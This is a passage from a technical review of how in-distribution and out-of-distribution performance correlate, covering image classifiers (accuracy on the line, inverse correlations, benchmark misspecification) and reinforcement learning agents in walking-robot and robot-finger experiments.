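Q has negative effective robustness but is the best choice under this shift, because it labels more of the shifted pictures correctly than the other two. R started as a model exactly on the line, with accuracies of 95% and 87.9%, and was changed to replace half of its answers with random guesses among the ten classes. It has the highest effective robustness of the three but is useless. *Accuracy on the Line* describes mixing in random guesses as an easy way to get above the trend. Effective robustness is therefore useful for judging training methods, but only alongside both accuracies.

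By 2021, few methods had produced classifiers that lay above the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. Adversarial training, data augmentation and several other techniques meant to increase robustness had not beaten ordinary training on shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and FMoW. Pretraining on other data sometimes did better. Models trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lay above the CIFAR-10 line, but they ended up on it if they were then trained on CIFAR-10 as well.

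### Why a mild shift gives a line

A simple model explains how such different classifiers can end up on one line. Suppose each picture is a list of d numbers and there are two classes. The pictures of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights θ, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

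Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probit-scaled accuracy is just the ratio inside the brackets, which compares the separation between the classes with the noise.

Now let the shift change the centre to αμ + βΔ and the noise to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting the new values into the ratio gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

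The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term varies between classifiers, but in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last factor is typically about 1/√d in size. That is about 0.003 for the 100,000 dimensions that *Accuracy on the Line* uses in a simulation. With that simulation's values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy (a probit of 2) has an OOD accuracy of about 92% (a probit of 1.4).

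This result requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers' weights. An adversary who knows the weights can remove the line by choosing a Δ that hurts some classifiers much more than others. Pretraining can also break the line, but favourably, if the extra data contain information about Δ.

The linear relationship also fails if the shift changes the shape of the noise. If the original noise is stronger in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, classifiers that rely on the directions with less noise lose the most accuracy, even if their ID accuracy was the same as the others'. This prediction held on CIFAR-10, where R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when the added noise had the same shape as the variation in the images.

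### Inverse correlations and how studies miss them

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If most training photos of cows show grass, a classifier can gain ID accuracy by treating grass as a sign of a cow. When the shift puts cows on sand and camels on grass, the models that relied most on the background lose the most accuracy. The shift is then no longer independent of the weights, because it reverses a correlation the models learned.

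Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such reversals on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. To cover a wider range of behaviour, they trained 24,000 more with a method that makes several copies of the last layer rely on different features.

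For nearly all of the ten networks, longer retraining was associated with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences among the ordinary models were small, and the pattern was sometimes visible only on an enlarged plot, but it was obvious with the more varied models. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, which suggests that training helped up to a point, after which the networks fitted details specific to the original hospitals.

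Teney and colleagues then showed how an ordinary study would have missed this. They kept only the models retrained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. Fixing the length of training had narrowed the ID range, and pooling the networks had hidden the trend within each one.

Selecting models by ID score has the same effect. A researcher who keeps only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy discards any version with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues give the example of a benchmark paper that tuned every method for ID performance, obtained ID accuracies of 98% to 99%, and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy, but the tuning had left almost no variation in ID accuracy from which to detect one.

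Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to different extents on four of five further datasets, this time with standard architectures and training methods. On two of these datasets (research-paper abstracts from different years, and birds on land and water backgrounds), the training pass with the best ID accuracy was usually not the one with the best OOD accuracy. The researchers say it is difficult to estimate how common this is in general. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can be avoided, since methods that build in knowledge about tissue images have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in these experiments.

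Mislabelled training data can also reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label. They then changed some labels at random and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

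They repeated the test with over 400 models on a version of FMoW, a satellite image dataset, where the region of the world partly predicted the label. The label noise rate was 0.5, far higher than most benchmark builders would accept.

| Training condition | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, fitted completely | Positive |
| Noisy labels, fitted completely | Negative |
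| Noisy labels, not fitted completely | Positive but weaker |

The models in the last row were smaller, more strongly regularised, or stopped early in training. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the results to how networks memorise wrong labels. No useful feature explains a wrong label, so the network has to put weight on irrelevant ones. This does little harm while the irrelevant features are distributed as they were in training, but a shift can change all of them at once. In their simulations with linear models, collecting more data at the same noise rate raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

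In these datasets, the correlation reversed only when spurious features were combined with noisy labels; with clean labels, it stayed positive. A shortcut in the data therefore does not by itself determine the sign of the correlation, which also depends on how the models trained.

### The misspecification argument

Domain generalisation tries to build classifiers that work on new sources of data. By 2020 the field had many specialised training methods, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best of them on seven datasets. This was puzzling because ordinary training uses any feature that helps ID, including spurious ones, so it should do worse than methods designed to avoid spurious features.

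Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute accuracy on the line to flaws in the benchmarks. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. If a benchmark still shows a strong line, its shift does not penalise that reliance, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness. They checked the leading datasets and found that most still showed the line.

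Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the classifier learned to detect the tube. Suppose one such model scores 92% at the training hospital and another, which relies only on the lungs, scores 85%. The first might score 90% at a second hospital where most patients have also been treated, but only 60% in an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, while the other scores 85% at both. A benchmark that used only the second hospital would rank the models in the same order as the training hospital, so anyone choosing by score would pick the model that misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

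The argument is convincing about what a strong line fails to establish. It is harder to judge the test itself from a line, because the line also depends on the models. If all the models rely on the chest tube to the same degree, their order will not reverse even in the emergency department. All of them will lose accuracy there, and those better at reading lungs may still score higher. Teney and colleagues' vertical line shows how easily a population of models can be too uniform to reveal a trade-off, so a test of a benchmark needs models that differ in the features they use.

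A dataset can also contain both kinds of shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets of pictures on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Their method adjusts each subset step by step to make the correlation as low as possible. They then measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

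On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full OOD set of 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (below −0.3) made up about half of a set of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photos, and only 6% of PACS, which tests whether classifiers can recognise objects in sketches. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in subsets of the most frequently misclassified pictures, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. Spearman's rho showed the same pattern as Pearson's r.

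One objection is that a search for negative correlations will tend to find them. The reversal also appears when the final measurement is made on models that were not used in the search, which partly answers the objection, but users may still never encounter such a subset on its own. The chest X-ray subset did contain more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung, which could matter in a clinic that sees many such patients. Attempts to describe the natural-photo subsets in words gave no consistent results.

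Another reply, which Salaudeen and colleagues themselves discuss, is that a feature should not count as spurious if it helps on the OOD data as a whole. This is a fair point for someone who cares only about average accuracy on data like the full OOD set, and for them the positive correlation is the relevant one. But for patients in the subset, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy makes a wrong diagnosis more likely.

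### Choosing models by the line

A strong linear trend is still useful for choosing a model if the shift in deployment resembles the one in the test. According to *Accuracy on the Line*, the trend often holds across a family of related shifts, such as several new collections of the same kind of photo, so a test on one shift can support the choice under the others. This is consistent with the misspecification argument, because a reliable ID ranking under shifts like those tested is not evidence of how a model will behave when a shortcut fails.

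The score the user needs also matters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing classifiers on data from several sources, calls the line a useful heuristic for model selection. But its experiments, which varied how strongly an example's source predicted its label and measured each model's accuracy on its worst group, showed no strong correlation between ID and OOD scores. They used five random seeds, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. FMoW also uses accuracy in the worst region, yet its R² is 0.984, so the line can hold for worst-group scores.

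Checking whether in-distribution and OOD accuracy follow a line normally requires labelled OOD pictures, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues showed that, for neural networks, agreement can be used instead. Agreement is the share of pictures to which two networks give the same label, so measuring it requires no correct answers. When accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, with almost the same slope and intercept. On CIFAR-10.1, the slopes were 0.842 for accuracy and 0.857 for agreement. On Camelyon17, both fit a line poorly, with an R² of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. A user can therefore check whether agreement follows a line and, if it does, use that line to predict OOD accuracy with an average error of 2 percentage points or less.

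### From pictures to agents

A classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next, whereas an agent's mistakes can compound over an episode. Suppose two walkers each take 1,000 actions per episode and fall at the first serious mistake. One acts correctly 99.99% of the time and the other 99.95%. Classifiers with those accuracies would be almost indistinguishable, but the first walker finishes 90% of its episodes and the second 61%. If a heavier body causes both to make mistakes 20 times as often, the first finishes about 14% and the second almost none. A third walker slightly worse than the second would also finish almost none, so noise would decide which of those two ranked higher. Some agents can also recover from a mistake, and a shift may affect that ability separately from how often they make mistakes.

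Every classifier in a comparison labels the same OOD pictures, but an agent's actions determine what it observes next. A walker that stumbles with the heavier body reaches poses that a steadier walker with the same body never encounters, so the two experience different distributions of observations. This undermines the explanation for the line, which requires a shift that is independent of the models. It also complicates the agreement method, because two policies that choose different actions soon see different situations, and researchers would have to compare them on a fixed set of recorded observations.

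Accuracy runs from 0 to 100% on every dataset, and random guessing gives a known baseline. Return has no common scale. It can be negative or have no upper limit, and multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers without changing which policy is better. Probit scaling works for a success rate, such as the share of episodes in which a robot reaches its goal, but not for return in general. To calculate effective robustness for agents, a researcher must first choose a scale and a curve for predicting OOD return, and a different choice can change the result from positive to negative. Computing rho and tau within a single task avoids this problem.

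## Simulated walking robots: training return against test scores in 2019

Zhao and colleagues used five simulated tasks to ask whether training return is a valid basis for choosing among agents. One of the tasks, Walker2d, resembles the two-legged walker used as an example so far. The researchers trained agents in an almost noise-free simulator and tested them with noise or altered physics. Of their 20 correlations between training return and test score, 18 were negative. The experiment shows that the agents were fragile, but the correlations are weaker evidence, partly because the training returns probably came from different conditions.

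### Agents and tests

Walker2d, Hopper (one leg) and HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional model of a running animal) have to move forward. In the other two tasks, a cart has to balance one pole in one case and two poles joined end to end in the other. In ordinary training, only the starting state and the agent's own exploration are random.

Zhao and colleagues compared three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and DDPG, and then modified PPO in several ways:

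- an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random;
- a smaller network, with 16 units in each of two hidden layers instead of 64;
- a structured control net, which adds a linear controller to a nonlinear one;
- adversarial noise in the observations during training;
- random noise during training, or physical parameters that vary between episodes.

Each type of agent was trained 12 times per task with different random seeds, then tested for 20 episodes per condition. The tests were of four kinds. Observation noise adds random errors to what the agent senses, and action noise adds them to its motor commands. Environment noise redraws physical parameters such as wind at every time step, while domain shift draws them once and keeps them for the whole episode. For the walker, these parameters are body mass, wind, friction and gravity.

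### The area under the shift curve

Nobody knows in advance how much noise a robot will meet, so Zhao and colleagues tested each policy π at a series of strengths σ₁ to σ_N and combined the returns into one score:

AUC(π) = Σ Δσ · η_σₙ(π)

Here η_σₙ(π) is the policy's average return at strength σₙ, and Δσ is the step between strengths. The sum approximates the area under the curve (AUC) of return against strength. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO earned 2,522 with observation noise of 0.2 and 938 with noise of 0.4. PPO trained with observation noise earned 3,036 and 1,304. Over those two strengths, the sum is 0.2 × 3,460 = 692 for ordinary PPO and 0.2 × 4,340 = 868 for PPO trained with noise.

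The area gives one ranking per type of shift instead of one per strength, but a longer series of strengths favours agents that cope with strong noise. The area also includes weak shifts, under which agents should perform much as they did in training. This should raise the correlation with training return, which makes negative values more surprising.

### Twenty correlations

PPO's return on Walker2d was about 3,720 without noise. It fell to 938 with observation noise of 0.4 and to 920 with action noise of 0.4. TRPO was usually the most robust of the three standard algorithms on this task, but PPO did better on the pole-balancing tasks.

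For the correlations, Zhao and colleagues used seven variants of PPO.

| Test | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | One pole | Two poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | −0.760 | −0.203 | −0.946 | −0.132 | −0.033 |
| Action noise | −0.722 | −0.346 | −0.843 | −0.584 | −0.732 |
| Environment noise | −0.457 | −0.473 | −0.046 | −0.665 | 0.025 |
| Domain shift | −0.424 | −0.415 | −0.477 | −0.630 | 0.324 |

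They do not name the coefficient, but it cannot be a rank correlation. For seven agents without ties, rho must be a multiple of 1/28 and tau an odd multiple of 1/21, and none of the 20 values fits either pattern. The coefficient is almost certainly Pearson's r, which a single agent with extreme scores can dominate.

With seven agents, r must be above about 0.75 or below about -0.75 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 values are. The 20 results are also not independent, because the four correlations for each task use the same training returns. The negative signs on four of the five tasks still form a pattern, but it is based on only seven agents.

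Zhao and colleagues also plotted Pareto frontiers, which join the agents that no other agent beats on both scores. They took these as evidence that it is hard to do well in both training and testing, but a Pareto frontier always slopes downwards, because any agent that another beats on both scores is left out. The six walkers in the first worked example have a frontier too, running from A to B, although their training returns and test scores are positively correlated (rho = 0.43).

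### Training returns from different conditions

Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Tasks and Domains* (2020), extends the experiment. It plots nine variants of PPO, four of them trained with noise or varied physics. It reports the same 20 correlations as the 2019 paper, which reports seven variants. If those seven are among the nine, at least two of them were trained with noise or varied physics.

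This matters because an agent that trains with noise also collects its training return with noise. The thesis gives enough numbers to check the effect for five agents on Walker2d. (The noise-free figure for ordinary PPO is an average of four measurements.)

| Training condition | Training return | Noise-free test return | AUC, observation noise | AUC, action noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,129 | 3,721 | 914 | 846 |
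| Observation noise | 1,424 | 3,683 | 1,456 | 2,078 |
| Action noise | 2,695 | 3,597 | 1,173 | 1,163 |
| Environment noise | 3,261 | 3,762 | 849 | 780 |
| Varied physics | 2,445 | 3,418 | 1,114 | 1,082 |

The agent trained with observation noise had by far the lowest training return. In the noise-free simulator, however, it scored only 1% lower than ordinary PPO, and under action noise it scored more than twice as high.

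For these five agents, rho between training return and AUC is −0.9 under both types of noise. Replacing training return with noise-free test return, which is the ID return for an ordinary simulator, changes rho to −0.6. The sign is the same, but much of the order of the noise-free returns could be chance, because they differ by only 344 points and the thesis reports spreads of roughly 340 to 550 around each of them. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated bodies driven by muscles, avoids confusing training performance with noise-free performance by reporting success in the training environment, with its usual noise, separately from the zero-noise point of its robustness tests.

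The entropy bonus may cause a similar problem. During training, PPO chooses actions at random around a mean. In a later experiment on the same kind of task, Zhao tested policies by always taking the mean action. If the tests here did the same, that would help explain why ordinary PPO earned 3,129 in training but about 3,720 in the noise-free test. An agent with an entropy bonus acts more randomly, so its training return would be lower than its mean actions can achieve. The correlations are also most negative for action noise, averaging −0.65 over the five tasks against −0.32 to −0.41 for the other tests, which is consistent with random actions lowering the training return while preparing the agent for action noise.

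One of the 20 values, the correlation of −0.046 for HalfCheetah under environment noise, may be wrong. The 2019 paper lists two environment-noise scores for HalfCheetah, 1,936 and 1,165, that are identical to Hopper's. The thesis corrects them to 3,899 and 3,634 but leaves the correlation unchanged. With the corrections, every variant scores about the same under environment noise as under domain shift, so the true correlation is probably closer to the −0.477 found for domain shift.

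### Best runs and PPO variants

The comparison represents each variant by its run with the highest training return, which favours variants whose runs differ a lot. The best of 12 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a variant with a standard deviation of 400 points gains about 650, and one with 200 gains about 325. If methods with more variable runs also generalise worse, choosing the best run makes the correlation more negative. But Zhao and colleagues report similar results with averages over seeds, so this selection probably doesn't explain why the correlation is negative.

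The choice of variants is a more serious concern. All of them are versions of PPO, and most include a change that might be expected to improve robustness. Ordinary PPO already does well on these tasks, so these changes can lower training return more than they can raise it. A strong standard method and robustness-oriented modifications of it will therefore tend to show a negative correlation, but adding a few badly tuned agents could make it positive.

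The result is relevant to choosing among these variants, but a user of ordinary PPO cannot use it to decide which of 12 training runs to keep, because Zhao and colleagues report no correlation across runs of the same variant.

### One run over time

Zhao and colleagues also followed PPO on Walker2d during training. Training return and test score rose together at first, but then the test score fell while training return kept rising. They interpret this as overfitting to the simulator.

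The correlation across checkpoints of one run helps a researcher decide when to stop training, and the correlation across finished agents helps decide which agent to use. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose training return rises at each of ten checkpoints in one run, while the test scores are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 55, 45, 35 and 25. Rho is 1 over the first six checkpoints, −1 over the last four and 0.39 over all ten. The overall value depends on how long the researcher kept training past the peak, and it does not show that the sixth checkpoint was the best.

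Training time can also affect the comparison across agents. The PPO settings specify 4 million training steps. A variant that learns quickly may be well past its peak test score by then, while a slower one is still near its own. The faster variant would then have the higher training return but the lower test score, even if their peak test scores were equal. Comparing the variants at several stages of training would show whether this happened.

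A late decline can have causes other than overfitting. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, and in all five runs the policies eventually got noticeably worse without any deliberate distribution shift. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that estimates from training episodes tended to rise too smoothly, hiding real drops that separate validation episodes captured. Part of the fall on Walker2d could therefore be a loss of walking skill rather than of robustness to noise. Testing each checkpoint without noise would distinguish the two.

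Still, there are good reasons to expect some overfitting. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a "simulation optimization bias" for an agent trained on n randomly drawn versions of a simulator:

bias = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

θ stands for the policy's parameters, Ĵₙ is the average return over the n versions, J is the average over all possible versions, and E averages over the random draws. The best policy for a particular sample benefits from that sample's peculiarities, so its score on that sample is too high on average. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related gap and stop training when it is small enough. But their method covers only variation within the training distribution and gives no guarantee outside it.

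### Modifications that helped

The smaller network raised the average test score in all 20 combinations of task and test, though some of the gains were tiny. The entropy bonus raised it in 18, with the largest gains on Walker2d, where the score under action noise rose from 846 to 2,844. Varying the physics during training raised it in 19, according to the thesis's corrected figures. Adversarial noise often made scores worse. Training with observation noise worked well on HalfCheetah but failed on the two-pole task, where the score under environment noise fell from 7,495 to 313.

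There is some theory behind the entropy result. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study agents that maximise

E[ Σ (reward + α · entropy of the action distribution) ]

and prove that this protects against certain changes in physics and reward. The set of changes grows with the policy's entropy, and robustness requires a fairly large α. In one of their experiments, an agent pushed an object to a goal after they had added an obstacle. The policy that acted randomly often got around it, while the deterministic one almost always hit it. The proof for changed physics requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one the user cares about, so it supports the Walker2d result only loosely. Entropy can also do harm: *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that it can lead training to worse policies on complex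 control tasks.

### Later results

Later experiments confirm that standard agents are fragile. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark of over 60 tasks with disturbed observations, actions, rewards and physics, found clear deficiencies in PPO and other current algorithms. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), PPO's return collapsed once mass, friction and similar parameters left the training range. Varying the physics during training slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

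The evidence for an unavoidable trade-off has weakened. RAPO, the 2026 paper's method, had returns close to PPO's inside the training range and kept high returns far outside it, but needed more computation per step. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method matched or beat the other methods' final training returns on five MuJoCo tasks and was more robust to changed physics. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents were more robust to changes in actions, physics and rewards if small changes to the policy's parameters had little effect on its reward.

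Some methods still improve one score while lowering the other. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compared standard training with training against an adversary and found that optimality and robustness conflict in practice, although theory suggests that they can be compatible. The sign of a correlation across agents will therefore depend on which robust methods the population includes. If the population consisted of agents trained with PPO and methods like RAPO, ID returns would be nearly equal and OOD returns very different, so the correlation could easily be close to zero.

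## A robot finger: 11,520 policies under graded shifts

Träuble and colleagues trained 11,520 policies for a simulated robot finger, tested them on objects of unfamiliar colour and shape, and ran some of them on the real robot. Training return predicted which policies performed better with a new colour if the network processing the camera image had already seen that colour. If the colour was also new to the network, training return no longer predicted the ranking, but a quick test of the network did. These correlations are much less likely to be due to chance than those from the seven walking agents in the 2019 experiment. They still need careful interpretation because nearly all the policies for the easier task scored close to the maximum in training, and many policies shared an image network.

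### Encoders and policies

The finger has three joints and moves in a bowl-shaped arena that contains a coloured cube. In the reaching task, it has two seconds to touch the cube, which sits at a random position. In the pushing task, it has four seconds to move the cube to a random target.

A camera films the arena, and a neural network called an encoder compresses each image into 10 numbers. Träuble and colleagues trained 240 encoders as parts of variational autoencoders, in which a second network learns to rebuild the image from those numbers. Training improves both networks while limiting how much information the numbers can carry. The encoders differed in the strength of this limit, how it was phased in, whether the training images had added noise, whether training used weak supervision, and the random seed.

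The researchers then froze the encoders, so training a policy could not change them. Each policy received the encoder's 10 numbers along with the exact angles and speeds of the joints and, in the pushing task, the target. So the encoder was the policy's only source of information about where the cube was.

The policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus.

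| Task | Encoders | Policies per encoder | Policies | Training steps per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 240 | 20 | 4,800 | 400,000 |
| Pushing | 96 | 10 | 960 | 3 million |

Policies that shared an encoder differed only in their random seed. Träuble and colleagues then repeated both sets of runs with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer that tends to make the policy ignore inputs it does not need. This doubled the number of policies from 5,760 to 11,520. In simulation, they averaged each policy's return under each condition over 200 episodes with random cube positions.

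### From new colours to the real robot

The cube could have any of 12 colours. The encoders trained on eight of them, and the policies trained on four of those eight. This gives two degrees of colour shift, which the researchers call OOD1 and OOD2.

| Test | New to the policy | New to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ID: the policy's four training colours | No | No |
| OOD1: the encoder's other four colours | Yes | No |
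| OOD2: the remaining four colours | Yes | Yes |
| A sphere instead of a cube | Yes | Yes |
| The real robot | Yes | Yes |

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, explains why the distinction matters. The encoder's output should still describe the scene correctly with OOD1 colours, so any loss of return comes from the policy, whereas with OOD2 colours the output may be wrong. A study that grouped both as "new colours" would mix the two causes.

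In the reaching task, the reward at each time step is

r_t = −750 (d_t − d_(t−1))

where d_t is the distance from the fingertip to the cube. If we add up the rewards over an episode, the intermediate distances cancel:

return = 750 (d_start − d_end)

In the reaching task, return depends only on how much closer the finger has moved to the cube by the end of the episode, so a policy gets the maximum return by touching the cube. Almost all reaching policies came close to this maximum in training. The pushing reward has similar terms for moving the finger to the cube and the cube to the target. It also adds a bonus at every step for the overlap between the cube and the target, so a policy that gets the cube there sooner has a higher return. Pushing returns varied more, although almost all pushing policies also learned the task satisfactorily.

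### Training return and new colours

Träuble and colleagues computed rank correlations between ID, OOD1 and OOD2 returns. On both tasks, policies with higher ID return also tended to have higher OOD1 return, and this correlation was stronger with regularisation. ID return did not correlate with OOD2 return. OOD1 and OOD2 return correlated moderately on both tasks, with and without regularisation.

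So someone who expects the cube to change to a colour the encoder was trained on has some reason to pick the policy with the best training return. If the colour is also new to the encoder, training return doesn't help in choosing among these policies, and a test on OOD1 colours would be a better guide.

Regularisation lowered training return, slightly in reaching and markedly in pushing, but generally raised return on new colours, especially OOD1 colours. Within both the regularised and the unregularised sets, higher ID return went with higher OOD1 return, but the regularised runs had lower ID and higher OOD1 returns than the unregularised ones. Träuble and colleagues analysed the two sets separately. Pooling them would have combined a positive relation within each set with a negative one between the sets, so the overall correlation could have been positive or negative.

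### How the encoder changes the order

Dittadi shows that when an encoder receives an image of a cube in an unfamiliar colour, the image rebuilt from the encoder's 10 numbers has a cube in a familiar colour, often rotated wrongly. Errors were more likely when the new colour was unlike any of the training colours, as with yellow. A policy trained on these numbers can do exactly what it learned to do and still miss, because the numbers represent a different scene.

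A small model shows how this affects the correlations. Suppose that a policy's final distance from the cube is the sum of three independent errors:

- a skill error, which is present in every test;
- a policy error, which appears with any colour new to the policy;
- an encoder error, which appears only with colours new to the encoder.

Let their standard deviations across policies be 1, 2 and 4 millimetres. Pearson's r between the tests is then

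- ID and OOD1: 1/√(1 + 4) = 0.45
- ID and OOD2: 1/√(1 + 4 + 16) = 0.22
- OOD1 and OOD2: √(1 + 4)/√(1 + 4 + 16) = 0.49

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in the experiment. Skill carries over completely in this model, since a policy that stops a millimetre short in training also stops a millimetre shorter with every new colour. The correlation between ID and OOD2 return is low only because skill accounts for 1/21 of the variation in OOD2 error. A correlation near zero can therefore occur when the policies are all about equally skilled and something else separates their OOD returns, so it does not show that the training was useless or that the policies overfitted to their training colours.

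### A cheap test of the encoder

If the encoder determines the order, it should be possible to predict the order by testing encoders alone. Träuble and colleagues had images labelled with seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. For each encoder, they trained small neural networks to predict the factors from its 10 numbers, using images with some of the colours. They then measured the prediction errors on images with a shift. The score is

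GS = −(1/6) Σ_k (average absolute error on factor k) / s_k

where GS stands for generalisation score and s_k puts the factors on a common scale. The sum leaves out colour, because colour is what changed. There is one score for OOD1 colours, one for OOD2 colours and one for photographs of the real robot. A policy for the reaching task takes about 1,000 times as much computation to train as one of these predictors, and a pushing policy about ten times more than that.

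*Representation Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives rank correlations between encoder scores and the returns of reaching policies. These values are from the end of training, without regularisation.

| Score of the encoder | ID return | OOD1 return | OOD2 return |
|---|---|---|---|
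| Error in rebuilding familiar images | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.02 |
| Factor prediction, familiar images | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Factor prediction, OOD2 colours | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Factor prediction, real photographs | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Scores on familiar images predicted ID and OOD1 return to some extent, but not OOD2 return. Only scores on shifted images predicted OOD2 return, and they did not predict ID or OOD1 return. With regularisation, the correlation between the score on OOD2 colours and OOD2 return was 0.89. Most of this correlation came from how well the predictors recovered the cube's position and rotation, which makes sense because the policies already had the joint angles.

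The size of the correlation matters to someone choosing an encoder. If scores and OOD2 returns were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.80, the highest-scoring of ten encoders would have an expected OOD2 return 1.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation were zero, choosing by score would be no better than choosing at random.

The correlation also rose during training, as the explanation predicts. For policies without regularisation, the score on OOD2 colours correlated with OOD2 return at 0.43 after 20,000 training steps, 0.72 after 50,000 and 0.80 after 400,000. Early on, policies still differ in how well they can reach for anything. Once they have all learned to reach, the remaining differences come mainly from the encoder.

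To save computation, Dittadi suggests computing the score for every encoder on labelled photographs from the real robot and training policies only on the best few. Training and evaluating the 11,520 policies took about 87 CPU-years, while the encoders took less than one GPU-year, so discarding most encoders early would save nearly all of the computation. The test requires labelled images of the expected shift. It also seems to work only if the predictor resembles the policy. When the researchers used decision trees to predict the factors of familiar images, the correlation with OOD1 return was 0.09, compared with 0.32 for neural networks.

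The shift in the test need not match the shift in use exactly. The score on real photographs correlated at 0.63 with return on new colours in simulation, although photographs differ from simulated images in many ways besides colour. Part of this correlation may arise because half of the encoders had trained on noisy images, which helped with both shifts. Someone who already intends to train with noise needs the correlation among only the encoders trained that way, which could be lower.

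### Adjusting for a confounder

Many researchers had expected policies to generalise better if the encoder's representation was disentangled, meaning that each number in it tracks one factor, such as the cube's rotation. Träuble and colleagues found only weak positive correlations between OOD1 return and some measures of disentanglement. They suspected a confounder, because disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative, as measured by factor prediction on familiar images, and this might have caused the higher returns.

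They checked whether the more disentangled of two equally informative encoders led to higher return. They predicted each return by averaging the returns of the five cases with the most similar factor-prediction accuracy. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual return and correlated the difference, called the residual, with disentanglement. For example, if an encoder's policies get a return of 70 and the five most similar cases average 66, the residual is 4.

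| Measure of disentanglement | Correlation with OOD1 return | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| SAP | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The values are for reaching without regularisation. After the adjustment, the three positive correlations mostly disappeared, while the negative one for modularity hardly changed. Träuble and colleagues concluded that disentanglement in itself does not seem useful for OOD generalisation on these tasks.

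If a disentangled representation helps by making the cube's position easier to extract, and so raising accuracy, then subtracting the effect of accuracy also removes that benefit. The residuals don't show whether this is the case or accuracy is a true confounder. Either way, accuracy is a better guide than disentanglement for choosing an encoder.

Averaging only five cases also adds noise to the residuals. This noise alone would shrink any correlation by about a tenth, which is too little to explain a drop from 0.24 to 0.09.

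### A sphere and the real robot

Most reaching policies still got close to objects that were new to the encoder. When the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere in one of the policy's training colours, every reaching policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average, and the mean success score was about 95%, where 100% means touching the centre of a cube's face and 0% means no progress. With a sphere in an OOD2 colour, almost 70% of policies still got within 5 cm, and the average score was above 80%. The policies therefore remained fairly successful under the strongest simulated shift, even though their training returns did not predict how they ranked by OOD2 return with the cube.

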